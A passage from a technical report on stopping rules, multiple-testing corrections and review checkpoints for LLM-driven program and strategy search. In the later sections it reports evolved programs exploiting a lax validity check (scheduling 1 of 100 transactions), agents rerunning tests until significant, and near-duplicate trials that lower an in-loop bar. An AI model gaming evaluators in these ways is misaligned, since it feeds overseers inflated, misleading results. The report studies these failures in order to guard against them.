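where B is the budget, C is the cost of the first trial, and U is the expected gap between the first score and the best possible one. They tested this with U at 50 points and B − C at 10,000 seconds, which gives λ = 0.005 and values one point at 200 seconds. With this λ, the search's expected total cost is at most B. A single run can still go over, so it needs a hard cap too.

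The formula comes from a worst-case bound, so the search may stop with much of its budget unspent. To use the rest, users can halve λ each time the rule would end the search. A trial that is too expensive when λ is 0.005 may be acceptable when λ is 0.0025. The search can continue in this way until its money runs out, with the rule determining only which trials come first.

### Rules based on regret bounds

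Other rules for Bayesian optimisation ignore cost and estimate regret, which is how far the search is from the best possible score. The user chooses a tolerance ε and a risk δ, and the search stops once the regret is below ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, for example, the search stops once it has at least a 95% probability of being within 0.1 of the optimum.

One standard bound applies to searches that always try the candidate with the most optimistic plausible score. With high probability, the regret at trial t is at most

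2 × √β × σ + 1/t²,

where σ is the model's standard deviation for the chosen candidate and √β is a safety factor that grows slowly with t. In one example with four variables, √β is about 13 at trial 500. If σ is 0.1, the regret could therefore be as large as 2.59. Wang and colleagues derived a tighter bound, which lowers this to 1.80. Even so, σ would have to fall to roughly 0.006 before the search could stop with a tolerance of 0.1.

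They compared their bound with an earlier rule, the probabilistic regret bound, which draws many possible score functions from the model and checks how often the regret is small enough. Each entry in the table gives the average trial at which a rule stopped, and then the share of runs within the tolerance at that point. The target share was 95% for both rules.

| Task | Budget | First trial within tolerance | New bound | Probabilistic regret bound |
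|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random function of six variables, model given the true settings | 512 | 9.6 | 483.3 (100%) | 13.9 (96%) |
| The same kind of function, model learns its settings | 512 | 17.2 | 123.9 (72%) | 8.0 (20%) |
| Rosenbrock test function | 96 | 8.5 | 80.4 (100%) | 61.1 (96%) |
| Levy test function | 96 | 56.0 | 48.8 (42%) | 45.7 (42%) |
| Tuning a random-forest classifier | 128 | 25.0 | 57.3 (78%) | 15.0 (62%) |

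In the top row, the new bound is safe but uses about 50 times as many trials as necessary. In the second row, the model's settings have to be estimated from the data, and both rules stop too early in many runs. The guarantee holds only if the model is right, which nobody can be sure of in practice. Across all 14 tasks in the study, the new bound's success rate averaged 83.7%, which was higher than that of the other practical rules but well short of 95%.

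Regret bounds can also fail to stop a search. In 300 runs across six tasks, Xie and colleagues counted how often each rule failed to stop within 200 trials. Their own rule failed in 8 runs, the probabilistic regret bound in 34, and a rule that compares upper and lower confidence limits in 288. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the same kind of confidence-limit rule stopped after only about 10 trials on the task in the second row, with a success rate of 18%. The two teams used different tolerances and score scales, and a threshold that suits one problem can be far too strict or too lenient for another.

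Regret bounds are better for someone who needs evidence that a solution is close to the best possible, for example before finalizing an engineering design. The cost-based rule is better for someone who only wants to avoid wasting money. It can stop while the regret is still large if reducing it would cost too much.

### Estimating the chance of a new find

Some searches collect different kinds of finds, such as strategies, constructions or bugs, and have no single score to improve. They can stop when the next trial is unlikely to produce anything new. The Good-Turing estimate of that chance is

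f₁ / n,

where n is the number of trials so far and f₁ is the number of kinds found exactly once. To see why this works, suppose each trial yields one find and remove one trial at random from the record. Its find would be new to the remaining trials only if no other trial produced it, which is true of f₁ trials out of n. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces the estimate to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked on breaking the German navy's Enigma codes.

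Suppose 200 trials have found 40 kinds of solution, 12 of which have appeared only once. The chance that the next trial finds a new kind is about 12 / 200 = 6%. After 400 trials, six kinds have appeared only once, and the chance has fallen to about 6 / 400 = 1.5%. If each trial costs $5, the expected cost of finding a new kind has risen from about $83 to $333. Someone willing to pay up to $200 for a new kind should have stopped between trials 200 and 400.

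The most thorough tests of this estimate come from fuzzing, which looks for bugs by running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and can also go on forever. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, ran a fuzzer on an image-processing library for a week and counted each new path through the library's code as a discovery.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
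| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Chance that the next input finds a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Expected wait for a new path | 1.5 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Time since the last new path | 18 minutes | 31 seconds |

A patience rule would have done badly here. With a patience of 15 minutes, it would have stopped the search by hour 12, while new paths were still common. Yet the value in the last row would not have triggered a stop at hour 24, when new paths had become rare. Böhme found that the time since the last find often changed by up to four orders of magnitude within a minute. The Good-Turing estimate is much steadier because it uses the whole record.

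A related formula, Chao1, estimates how many kinds exist in total. It adds about f₁² / (2f₂) to the number already found, where f₂ is the number of kinds seen exactly twice. After 12 hours, the fuzzer had found 4,944 paths, 70 of them seen exactly twice, so the estimated total was about 6,370 and the search seemed 78% complete. After 24 hours, the estimate had fallen to about 5,200, and the search seemed 98% complete. Böhme suggests this would be a sensible time to stop. But the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths by the end of the week, so stopping after a day would have missed about 300. None of the paths found that week caused a crash, so missing these may not have mattered.

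A simpler policy is to stop when the rate of discovery falls below a set minimum. Liyanage, Lee and colleagues (2024) give the example of stopping a fuzzer when it covers fewer than 10 new branches of the code in 15 minutes.

### Two errors in counting new finds

The Good-Turing estimate is too high when a single run makes many discoveries at once. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example in which 99 test runs have covered four pieces of code exactly once, for an estimate of 0.04. The next run enters a rarely visited part of the program and covers about 1,000 new pieces, which raises the estimate to 10.21, even though a probability cannot exceed 1. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one piece of code covered exactly once. Only three of the 100 runs do, so the corrected estimate is 0.03. In tests on real software, a tester who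 relied on the original estimate would have wasted seven times as much time before stopping.

The same correction makes sense for automated search. If one evolved program introduces ten new techniques, it should count as one lucky trial rather than ten.

The estimate can also be too low when a search builds on its own finds. Many fuzzers modify inputs that reached new code, so each find makes others easier to reach. In Böhme's test, this caused the fuzzer's coverage of the library's code to jump from 70.5% to 83.3% between minutes 10 and 15, against a forecast of 71.7%. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that ordinary estimators substantially understate the remaining risk in such searches, and developed new estimators to correct for this bias. An engineer who relies on the ordinary ones may need to run the fuzzer for orders of magnitude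 longer to reach the intended level of safety.

Evolutionary searches such as AlphaEvolve also build on what they find, so a low Good-Turing estimate is weak evidence that they are finished. The estimate is more reliable for independent runs, if each run counts as one trial.

### Where open-ended search breaks the assumptions

Weitzman warned that the Pandora's Box model leaves out parallel trials, learning from one box about another, uncertain costs and new opportunities that appear during search. The omission of new opportunities matters most in open-ended search, because a language model that writes programs has no fixed set of boxes, and one successful program can make many others possible.

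Rules that look only one trial ahead undervalue such stepping stones. Suppose a new approach costs 1 to try and has a 10% chance of bringing an improvement worth 5. The expected gain is 0.5, so the rule stops the search. But if success would also lead to further work with a net value of 50, the trial is worth 0.1 × 55 = 5.5. The rule by Xie and colleagues also has this weakness. Its guarantee limits how much money the search wastes, but not how much value it misses by stopping.

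Bayesian optimisation also needs a measure of how similar two candidates are. This is easy to define for learning rates and layer sizes but much harder for arbitrary programs, because changing one line can make a program useless and two programs with very different code can do the same thing. Without a good measure, the model's predictions for untried candidates are unreliable, and so are the stopping rules that depend on them.

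Counting new finds requires deciding when two finds are of the same kind. If any difference in the code makes a program new, almost every find will be unique and the Good-Turing estimate will stay close to 100%. If programs are compared only by score, a completely new method that matches an old score will not count as new. The estimate also treats all new kinds as equally valuable, though most of them may be worthless.

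A wrong guess about the value of a success can also shift the stopping point a lot. In the Beta(1, 99) example, doubling that value moves the stopping point from 900 failures to 1,900. When scores depend partly on luck, a search might reasonably stop if its best score is no better than chance would produce.

These problems make it risky to let a stopping rule end an open-ended search for good. If the search saves its state, the rule can pause it instead. In the example, halving the cost of a trial moves the stopping point from 900 failures to 1,900, so a search that stopped at 900 would then be worth resuming. It could also be worth resuming when a stronger language model becomes available, since the earlier failures are weaker evidence of what the new model can find.

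## How the number of trials affects trust in the winner

When scores depend partly on luck, every extra trial gives a mediocre candidate another chance to score highest. The winner of a long search therefore needs stronger evidence than the winner of a short one. The stopping rules above leave out this effect and consider only the resources each trial uses.

### The best of many worthless candidates

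Suppose a search tries candidates that are all equally worthless, so their scores differ only by luck. If the scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the best of 10 candidates scores 1.54 on average, the best of 100 scores 2.51 and the best of 1,000 scores 3.24, according to the methods in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*.

For large N, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give the approximation

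K(N) = (1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, γ is about 0.577 and e is about 2.718. K(N) stays below √(2 ln N), so it keeps growing with N, but slowly.

Suppose 1,000 networks all have a true accuracy of 95%, and a search scores each one on its own random sample of 5,000 images. The standard error of each score is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 5,000), or 0.31 percentage points. The top-scoring network will therefore score about 96%, a point above its true accuracy. If the search scores them all on the same 5,000 images, as searches usually do, the networks' errors partly coincide and the exaggeration is smaller.

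Bailey and colleagues studied backtests, which simulate how a trading strategy would have performed in the past. Backtests are usually scored by the Sharpe ratio, a strategy's average return above that of a safe asset, divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns. With one year of data, the annual Sharpe ratio of a worthless strategy has a standard deviation of about 1, so the best of 10 worthless strategies has an expected ratio of about 1.5. With y years of data, the expected best of N worthless strategies falls to K(N) / √y. To keep that value below 1, a researcher with five years of data can test only about 45 strategies, and testing 1,000 requires nearly 11 years of data.

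A larger trial budget therefore requires a higher threshold for trusting the winner. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) had recorded 545 trials when it evaluated its planned trading strategies on 139 days of data. With that many trials, the best daily Sharpe ratio expected from luck alone is 0.26, far above what any of the strategies achieved. Roughly tripling the number of trials to 1,620 would raise this threshold only to about 0.29 over the same number of days.

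The deflated Sharpe ratio, a standard correction in finance, turns a strategy's margin over the bar into a probability:

Φ((SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − s × SR + (k − 1) / 4 × SR²)).

Here SR is the observed ratio per day, SR₀ is the bar, T is the number of days, and s and k measure how lopsided and how prone to extremes the returns are (0 and 3 for normally distributed returns). A strategy with a ratio of 0.10 per day over 139 days gets 88% if it is judged as the only strategy anyone tried, with a bar of zero, but 3% if it is judged as the best of 545, with a bar of 0.26.

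The correction needs a full count of the trials, but published results often leave out the failed ones. *VST* (2026) discloses more than most. It reports a Sharpe ratio of 0.71 for portfolios from a system of trading agents, and states that this is the median of the top 20 out of 852 candidates and that correcting for the breadth of the search would lower it.

When candidates really differ in quality, a longer search still tends to find a better one, but the winner's score also overstates its quality by more. Suppose a candidate's score is its true quality plus luck, each with a standard deviation of 1. The best of 100 candidates then scores about 3.5 above average, and the best of 1,000 about 4.6. In both cases half of that margin is quality and half is luck, so the winner's true quality rises from about 1.8 to 2.3 above average, and the exaggeration in its score rises by the same amount.

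Selection luck also disappears when the evaluator is exact. AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications is correct regardless of how many programs the system tried before finding it. Selection luck matters when a score covers only a sample of what people care about, such as accuracy on some images or profit in some years.

### Repeated looks at one comparison

Repeatedly testing the same comparison can also produce misleading results. Suppose a team compares a new training method with the current one, adds ten more training runs of each at a time, and stops as soon as the difference is significant at the 5% level. Significance at this level means that the p-value, the chance of a difference at least this large if the methods were equal, is below 0.05.

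With one look at the data, a comparison of two equally good methods produces a false alarm 5% of the time. With five evenly spaced looks, the rate is 14%, according to *Sequential Analysis*, a textbook chapter on designs with repeated looks. It reaches 37% with 100 looks and 53% with 1,000. Five tests on separate data would produce at least one false alarm 23% of the time. Repeated looks inflate the rate more slowly because each one includes the data from earlier looks.

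An agent that reruns a significance test after every experiment can easily run the test 100 times in a night. It can do this without intending to cheat, just by following an instruction to continue until the result is significant.

### Alpha-spending for planned looks

Alpha is the statisticians' name for the acceptable false-alarm rate. Alpha-spending divides it among the looks as follows:

1. Choose the overall rate, usually 5%, and the amount of data at which the comparison will end.
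2. Choose a spending function, which fixes how much of the 5% the looks may have used by the time any given share of the data is in.
3. At each look, calculate how much the function has newly released. Set the threshold so that the chance of a first false alarm at this look equals that amount.
4. Stop if the p-value is below the threshold. Otherwise continue to the next look, until the last one uses up the remainder.

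The older Pocock and O'Brien-Fleming corrections set significance thresholds for a fixed number of looks at the data. *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, a chapter on clinical trials, lists the thresholds for five looks and an overall false-positive rate of 5%.

| Look | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0158 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 0.0158 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 0.0158 | 0.0085 |
| 4 | 0.0158 | 0.0228 |
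| 5 | 0.0158 | 0.0417 |

Pocock's thresholds make it easier to stop early when the effect is large, which suits expensive experiments. O'Brien-Fleming thresholds reserve most of the 5% false-positive rate for the final test, making it almost as sensitive as if there had been no earlier tests.

One advantage of spending functions is that the schedule of looks can change. *Sequential Analysis* gives an example with looks planned after 66, 132 and 198 observations, at thresholds of 0.0226, 0.0217 and 0.0217. If the first look comes late, after 76 observations, the thresholds become 0.0253, 0.0204 and 0.0216. However, the guarantee fails if the results influence the timing, as when an agent looks again early because the last p-value was 0.03. A search that can't keep its timing independent of its results needs an "anytime-valid" p-value, which holds no matter when or why the experiment stops.

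Planning more looks at the data can increase the number of observations a trial needs. A trial with one look needs 168 observations to have a 90% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. With five looks under Pocock's rule, it may need up to 200, although it often stops sooner.

Even a valid early stop exaggerates the estimated effect, because an experiment is most likely to stop when chance has inflated its result. In one simulation in the clinical-trials chapter, the true effect was 0.35, but the average estimate among trials that reached significance was 0.53. Anyone who needs to know the size of an improvement, not just whether there is one, should measure it again on new data.

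### Alpha-investing for a stream of hypotheses

An automated search mostly tests many different hypotheses rather than the same one repeatedly. *Online multiple hypothesis testing* (Robertson, Wason and Ramdas, 2022) treats this as a separate problem, since the hypotheses arrive one by one and nobody knows how many there will be.

One solution is to divide the 5% significance threshold equally among all the hypotheses, so that each of 1,000 hypotheses is tested at 0.005%. If the search keeps adding hypotheses indefinitely, the thresholds must shrink towards zero, so a real improvement found late has almost no chance of passing.

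Alpha-investing accepts a weaker guarantee in return for more discoveries. It limits the proportion of reported discoveries that are false, rather than trying to prevent every false alarm. Specifically, Foster and Stine's *Alpha-Investing* controls the expected number of false discoveries divided by the expected number of all discoveries. The search begins with some "alpha-wealth", loses some with every failed test and gains some with every discovery. The gain is justified because each additional discovery allows slightly more false ones at the same proportion.

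Javanmard and Montanari (2016), in *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance*, write the rule as

wealth after the test = wealth before − α / (1 − α) if the test fails, or + b if it succeeds,

where α is the threshold for that test and b is a fixed reward. The search may choose any α whose cost it can afford. Suppose it starts with 0.025, uses a threshold of 0.005 and earns 0.025 per discovery. Each failure costs about 0.00503. After four failures, the search has too little left for a fifth test at the same threshold and must choose a stricter one. A discovery would pay for nearly five more tests.

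Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, built a related rule, LORD, into a system for AI agents that do research. It sets the threshold for test t at

α_t = g(t) × W₀ + (α − W₀) × Σ g(t − τ),

where α is the target rate, W₀ is the initial wealth, and the sum runs over the times τ of earlier discoveries. The weights g add up to 1 and shrink with time, so a recent discovery raises the threshold more than an old one. Sargsyan illustrates this with five ideas for improving a classifier, a target of 5% and an initial wealth of 0.005.

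| Test | p-value | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00009 | 0.00027 | Discovery |
| 2 | 0.04784 | 0.00247 | Not significant |
| 3 | 0.00001 | 0.00057 | Discovery |
| 4 | 0.32467 | 0.00290 | Not significant |
| 5 | 0.13846 | 0.00093 | Not significant |

The second idea would also have passed a fixed 5% threshold. The first discovery raised the next threshold ninefold, but one failure then reversed most of that increase.

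In a simulation with 2,000 hypotheses, about 1% of the discoveries under LORD were false, compared with 41% under a fixed 5% threshold. The target was 5%, so LORD was stricter than it needed to be and presumably missed some real effects.

The guarantee holds only if the p-values are valid and those of the worthless hypotheses are independent of the rest. Sargsyan therefore tests each hypothesis on its own validation data. At 500 examples per hypothesis, testing 2,000 hypotheses takes a million examples. Most automated searches instead score every candidate on the same data and use the scores to design the next one, so they can't rely on the guarantee.

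### A held-out test used once

The simplest remedy is to set some data aside before the search begins, choose the winner without it, and then score the winner on it once. Selection doesn't inflate that score, whether the search ran 10 trials or a million, because the held-out data had no influence on the choice.

Held-out data is independent of the search only the first time it is used. If the winner fails and the team searches for another, the held-out data becomes part of the search. A team that tests 20 worthless winners at the 5% level has about a 64% chance that at least one will pass. Bailey and colleagues criticise held-out tests because the method doesn't account for how many trials came before. They also point out that researchers often had access to the full data. They praise two researchers who presented a trading strategy at a conference and promised to publish its results six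 months later, on data that did not yet exist.

Agents need a stronger barrier than an instruction not to look at the validation files. Sargsyan built a sandbox in which those files do not exist while the agent's code is running, so the code cannot open them even with the exact path. The system's current release does not use the sandbox automatically, and the sandbox cannot hide a public dataset that comes with a standard software library.

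If a search has to check held-out data repeatedly, the evaluator can limit what each check reveals. The Ladder, an algorithm Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt published in 2015 for machine-learning competitions, releases a new score only when a candidate beats the previous best by a set margin, so the search can't build on small gains that are due to luck.

A held-out test set can also have too few examples to confirm a small improvement. In the image example, a fresh set of 5,000 images gives accuracy only to within about 0.6 points either way, so it can't confirm an improvement of 0.2 points.

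### A bar inside the search

These corrections usually come after the search, when the budget has been spent. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) describes a system by Eray Gençay that used a language model to search for trading strategies and logged every trial, so the correction used the true number of trials instead of an author's estimate. After the correction, none of the strategies still had a convincing advantage. In *Can a search hold its own bar?* (2026), Gençay then moved the correction into the search loop.

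In each trial, the model proposes a strategy, the system backtests it on 2017–2021 prices for 453 US stocks, and a critic suggests what to try next. The bar after N trials is

B = √(max(V, V_floor)) × K(N),

where V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios so far, V_floor is a minimum value for it, and K(N) is the formula for the best of N lucky draws. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, the bar is about 0.79 after 10 trials and 1.27 after 100. A candidate becomes the incumbent only if it beats the previous best and clears the bar. At the end, the system checks it again against the final bar, and reports "no certifiable discovery" if it fails.

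Of 37 searches with the bar, most of them with a budget of 100 candidates, 36 ended with no certifiable discovery. All 16 searches without the bar reported a strategy. Gençay then measured every selected strategy on later data, mostly from 2022 to 2025. For the searches without the bar on US stocks, the median Sharpe ratio was −0.22 with GPT-4.1 and 0.38 with Claude Sonnet 5. In every arm of the study, the 95% interval for the selected strategy included zero. The one strategy that cleared the bar had a Sharpe ratio of 0.58, with an interval from −0.29 to 1.54.

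The bar therefore changed what the system reported rather than what it found. The results are consistent with a market that has no real advantage to find, but they don't prove that rejecting so many strategies was correct. The intervals typically extended about 0.9 either way, so a modest real advantage could easily go undetected. Gençay also didn't plant a strategy known to work, so nobody knows how often the bar would reject a good one. All the results come from one system, with only three to five runs in each comparison.

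Gençay also used the bar to decide when to stop, rather than weighing expected gain against cost. The search ended once the bar had been at or above the best score for three evaluations in a row. On all three runs, the search stopped after 8 or 9 trials, about a twelfth of the usual number, and cost about $0.10 instead of $1.80. The selected strategies did about as well on later data as those from full-length searches, though the intervals are too wide to be sure. A rule this quick would also end a search whose good ideas come late, and the study included no such search.

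An alternative rule, modelled on alpha-investing, saved no compute. It gave each search 100 units of wealth, deducted one per trial and added 20 for each candidate that met the threshold. Each of the three runs earned one reward, for a candidate that later failed the final check, and then used its full budget.

### How mediocre trials lower the bar

A bar inside the loop is something that the search can influence. Another trial raises K(N) slightly, but if its score is close to the average, it also reduces the variance, and this second effect is larger. For a trial exactly at the average, Gençay derives

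change in log B ≈ −(1 / 2N) × (1 − 1 / ln N),

which is negative once N is above 2.7. At 30 trials, one more average candidate lowers the bar by about 1.2%.

Suppose 30 trials have a standard deviation of 0.40, so the bar is 0.83. The search then adds 30 slight variations that all score exactly the average. K(N) rises from 2.07 to 2.35, but the standard deviation falls to 0.28, so the bar drops to 0.66. A new candidate with a score of 0.75 would have failed before but now passes, even though the added trials provided no new information.

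Gençay tested two defences. The first is a floor of 0.12 on the variance, based on earlier searches, which limits how far the bar can drop. In the example, it would hold the bar at 0.81. The second allows the bar only to rise, which would keep it at 0.83. When Gençay inserted 30 near-average trials into 12 recorded searches, the bar fell by a median of 0.18 without either defence and by 0.05 with the floor. It did not fall at all with the second defence.

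The evidence that a model would exploit this is weak. When GPT-4.1's critic could see an unprotected bar, 69% of candidates were near-duplicates of earlier ones, compared with 65% when it could not see the bar. With a bar that could only rise, the share was 64%. Each figure comes from three runs, so the differences may be due to chance. A bar that can only rise also slightly discourages exploration, because an unusual candidate can raise it permanently.

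Near-duplicate trials also inflate the trial count. Gençay estimates that about 100 trials contained only six to eight independent patterns of returns, so a threshold based on 100 is too high. Using the smaller number during the search would be fairer but easier to game, because duplicates would then lower both parts of the formula. Gençay uses the full count during the search and reports the smaller one afterwards.

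### When more trials find faults in the evaluator

More trials can also mislead when luck plays no part, because a longer search is more likely to find a fault in the evaluator. In the IBM study of 40 runs per strategy, one task was to schedule the 100 transactions in each of three database workloads so that they finished as soon as possible. The validity check rejected schedules with repeated or invented transactions, but did not check whether any were missing.

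AdaEvolve's best program scheduled one transaction per workload and skipped the other 99. It scored 21,277, about four times the best earlier result. Oved and colleagues found such programs in 2 of AdaEvolve's 40 runs. A study of ordinary size, with three runs, would probably have missed the fault, because three runs drawn at random from the 40 would include at least one of those two only about 15% of the time.

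| Strategy | Best score | Transactions scheduled, out of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| AdaEvolve | 21,277 | 3 |
| OpenEvolve | 4,973 | about 255 |
| EvoX | 4,386 | 300 |

Only the lowest-scoring program did the whole job. OpenEvolve's program is the more worrying case because its score, 13% above EvoX's, looks like ordinary progress, whereas a fourfold jump makes people suspicious.

A higher threshold would not have caught either program. Because the workloads were random, Oved and colleagues rescored each run's best program to remove the luck of a single draw, and the faulty programs kept their lead. Held-out workloads would have given the same result with the same evaluator. Catching these programs takes a different kind of check, such as counting the scheduled transactions or having someone read the winning program.

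## Review points during a run

A review point is a moment during a run when a rule, a model or a person examines the search and decides whether to continue it, change its direction or end it. If someone reads the winning program only after the search ends and finds that it skips 99 of every 100 transactions, they have already paid for the whole run. Reading the best program found by the halfway point might have saved half of that money.

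### What a review needs

A reviewer can do little without saved state. For a search over programs, that state consists of the database of candidates and scores, the prompts and settings, the state of the random number generators and the budget counters. With these, the reviewer can pause the search for a decision without losing work, or return it to a point before something went wrong. Teams can easily neglect to save them. *AI Agents as a Research Team* (2026) describes a project in stellar spectroscopy whose surviving account lacks the complete prompts and configuration needed to reproduce the setup.

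The reviewer also needs a record of every trial and its cost, including failed trials. Scores alone are not enough, because a reviewer would have had to look at the schedule or the code to notice the transactions missing from OpenEvolve's program.

A rule is the cheapest way to review a run, but it checks only what its author thought of. A language model can read code and logs for a few cents to a few dollars. A person costs more and may take hours to reply, but is best placed to notice that the goal itself is wrong.

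Finally, the team should settle the possible decisions before the run starts. "Continue" keeps the budget unchanged, and "extend" adds to it. "Redirect" changes the goal, the evaluator or the candidate to build on. If the evaluator changes, the search must rescore its incumbent, because old and new scores are not comparable. "Stop" ends the run and returns the incumbent. Agreeing in advance on the evidence for each decision makes it harder to extend a run just because it has already used a lot of compute. If that evidence is a significance test, each review needs the correction for repeated looks.

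### How often to review

Frequent reviews cost money, while rare ones let a faulty search run for longer. In 1974, John Young derived a formula for a similar problem: how often a computer should save its work in case it crashes. Let R be the cost of a review, s the search's spending per hour, λ the number of times per hour that the search goes astray, and T the number of hours between reviews. Reviewing costs R / T per hour. A fault can begin at any point between two reviews, so it wastes T / 2 hours of spending on average, which comes to λ × s × T / 2 per hour. The total is lowest when these two costs are equal:

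T = √(2R / (λ × s)).

Suppose a review costs $50, and the search spends $20 an hour and develops a fault once every 40 hours on average. The best interval between reviews is then √(100 / 0.5), or about 14 hours. Reviews and wasted computing each cost about $3.50 an hour, roughly $1,190 a week in total. Without reviews, the search would waste all the computing after its first fault, on average about 129 of the week's 168 hours, or about $2,570.

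Because the formula takes a square root, someone who overestimates the fault rate by a factor of four will review only twice as often as necessary, which raises the total cost by a quarter. For the same reason, a review that costs a hundredth as much should happen ten times as often. If a model can do the review for 50 cents, the best interval falls to about 85 minutes. A search can also use both a model and a person. If the model catches three quarters of the faults, the person has only a quarter left to find and can review every 28 hours instead of every 14.

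The formula assumes that faults are rare compared with reviews. In the example, an exact calculation gives 16 hours instead of 14, but the longer interval saves only about 5 cents an hour. It also assumes that a fault wastes only the work that comes after it. This is true if the search saves its state after every trial, so that the reviewer can return to the last good state. If it saves its state only at reviews, each fault wastes all the work in the interval, and the best interval drops to 10 hours.

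The most important assumption is that a review always catches the fault. If each review catches it with probability q, the fault lasts for T × (1/q − 1/2) hours on average, and the best interval becomes

T = √(R / (λ × s × (1/q − 1/2))).

If each review has a 50% chance of detecting a fault, the interval shrinks to about 8 hours, and the total cost rises from about $7 to $12 an hour. The team also has to keep older saved states, because the most recent ones may already contain the fault. But this version of the formula assumes that each review has an independent chance of catching the fault, which is too optimistic if the reviewer consistently misses certain kinds of fault. The validity check that passed AdaEvolve's one-transaction schedule would have passed it again every hour. Repeating the same check more often only adds to the cost, but a different kind of reviewer could help.

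### Reviews at the end of a stage

Reviews can also be tied to stages of the work instead of elapsed time. The second version of The AI Scientist (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) divides each project into four stages, and a program called the experiment manager controls when the project moves to the next one. The system searches a tree in which each node is one experiment with its code, results and plots. The last column of the table gives the minimum number of nodes that Du and Chung (2026) allotted to each stage when they tested the system in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*

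| Stage | Work | When it ends | Nodes, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Build a minimal version of the idea | A basic prototype runs | 100 |
| 2 | Tune settings such as the learning rate | Training curves converge and the code runs on at least two datasets | 25 |
| 3 | Carry out the main experiments | The compute budget runs out | 100 |
| 4 | Remove parts of the method to see which ones matter | The compute budget runs out | 25 |

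After each stage, a language model picks the best node as the starting point for the next stage. The manager saves a checkpoint and repeats the chosen experiment several times with different random seeds. These repeats provide averages and error bars, but they run too late to correct the choice.

Stage 3 has an extra check, which suggests more complex experiments if the current ones finish far ahead of their time limit. This uses more of the budget, regardless of how promising the idea is. None of the exit criteria ends a project because the idea isn't working. One project tested a way of making networks better at combining familiar parts and found no significant improvement. It still became a paper that scored high enough for acceptance at a workshop, so running a failed idea to the end can have some value. A team with many ideas and little compute would probably prefer to drop such an idea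 after stage 2.

Choosing the best node at each stage also doesn't correct a poor choice of question, which can carry over from one stage to the next. In Du and Chung's test, the system had to find out whether a game-playing network plans ahead. From the records, they suggest that it and another baseline system began by looking for unsuitable things inside the network, which held back the later analysis.

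### A stronger model at sparse intervals

A review by a model can be worth the expense if that model is better than the ones doing the routine work. *SpecEvo* (Ha, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program search in which four copies of a small, cheap model write candidates continuously. After every 20 evaluations, a stronger model reviews the search and writes one new program. If this program passes a validity test, the small models write five variations on it.

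The kind of program depends on how badly the search has stalled. Let a be the number of evaluations since the best score last improved, and b the number since a candidate last earned a place in the archive, a collection of up to 50 good programs of different kinds. The stagnation signal is

max(min(1, a / 100), min(1, b / 20)).

When the signal is 0.4 or below, the stronger model combines ideas from several good programs. Between 0.4 and 0.7, it makes a targeted correction to the incumbent, and above 0.7 it tries a strategy that is not in the archive. For example, if the best score last improved 30 evaluations ago and the archive last changed 12 evaluations ago, the signal is 0.6, so the model corrects the incumbent.

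With 500 model calls per search, the stronger model made about 2.4% of the calls, and the system had the best average score on five of six mathematical tasks. A rival system that switches to a strong model partway through the search used that model for 89% of calls and scored lower on all six tasks. The next table shows how much the average score fell on two tasks when Ha and colleagues changed the reviews.

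| Change to the reviews | Packing circles in a rectangle | Heilbronn problem in a triangle |
|---|---|---|
| No stronger model | 2.25% | 9.42% |
| Kind of program chosen at random | 2.60% | 7.47% |
| Always combine ideas | 2.71% | 0.83% |
| Always correct the incumbent | 0.49% | 12.47% |
| Always try a new strategy | 1.97% | 7.76% |

On circle packing, reviews that made a random decision did no better than running without the stronger model, so the benefit came from the choice of decision, not from the review alone. On each task, always making one particular choice worked nearly as well as the full system, but that choice differed between tasks and nobody could have known it beforehand. The figures average only three runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

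Ha and colleagues also varied the number of evaluations between reviews. The stronger model did best with 20, and a small model that summarises successes, failures and common errors as advice for the others did best with 50. Young's formula would give the small model the shorter interval because its reviews use less compute, but the formula doesn't account for how much evidence has accumulated since the last review. Ha and colleagues suggest that giving advice requires enough trials to tell a recurring pattern from an isolated result, whereas a stalled search needs a quick response.

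A mistaken review does little harm in this system. The stronger model cannot stop the search or delete anything, and its program must meet the same standard as any other to enter the archive. At worst, a mistake wastes one expensive call and a handful of trials.

### Reviews that keep agents on course

A search without a score has no stagnation signal, and its agents may drift towards easy questions. Du and Chung address this in Station, an environment where six AI agents choose their own research directions, run experiments and publish papers for one another. A run lasts 300 ticks, and in each tick every active agent receives an update and responds once.

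In Station, one agent becomes the Supervisor, which may not run experiments or suggest topics. Every other agent, after its first 20 ticks, must submit a proposal and commit to it for at least 60 ticks. The Supervisor usually checks on progress every 10 ticks and rejects almost every request to change direction early. When the commitment ends, the agent can extend it or submit a new proposal.

The second kind is a self-assessment every 50 ticks, called Meta Reflection. The system temporarily replaces the agent's model with GPT-5.5 and asks it to assess the agent's work as an outside expert would. It draws the question from a set, which includes whether the agent exaggerates its results, changes direction too quickly or spends its time on trivial analysis. Because the first self-assessment can come before a 60-tick commitment ends, it mostly changes how an agent pursues its direction rather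 than the direction itself. One agent had been studying how a game-playing network represents walls and corridors. After the assessment, it applied the same method to movable boxes, which were much more relevant to planning.

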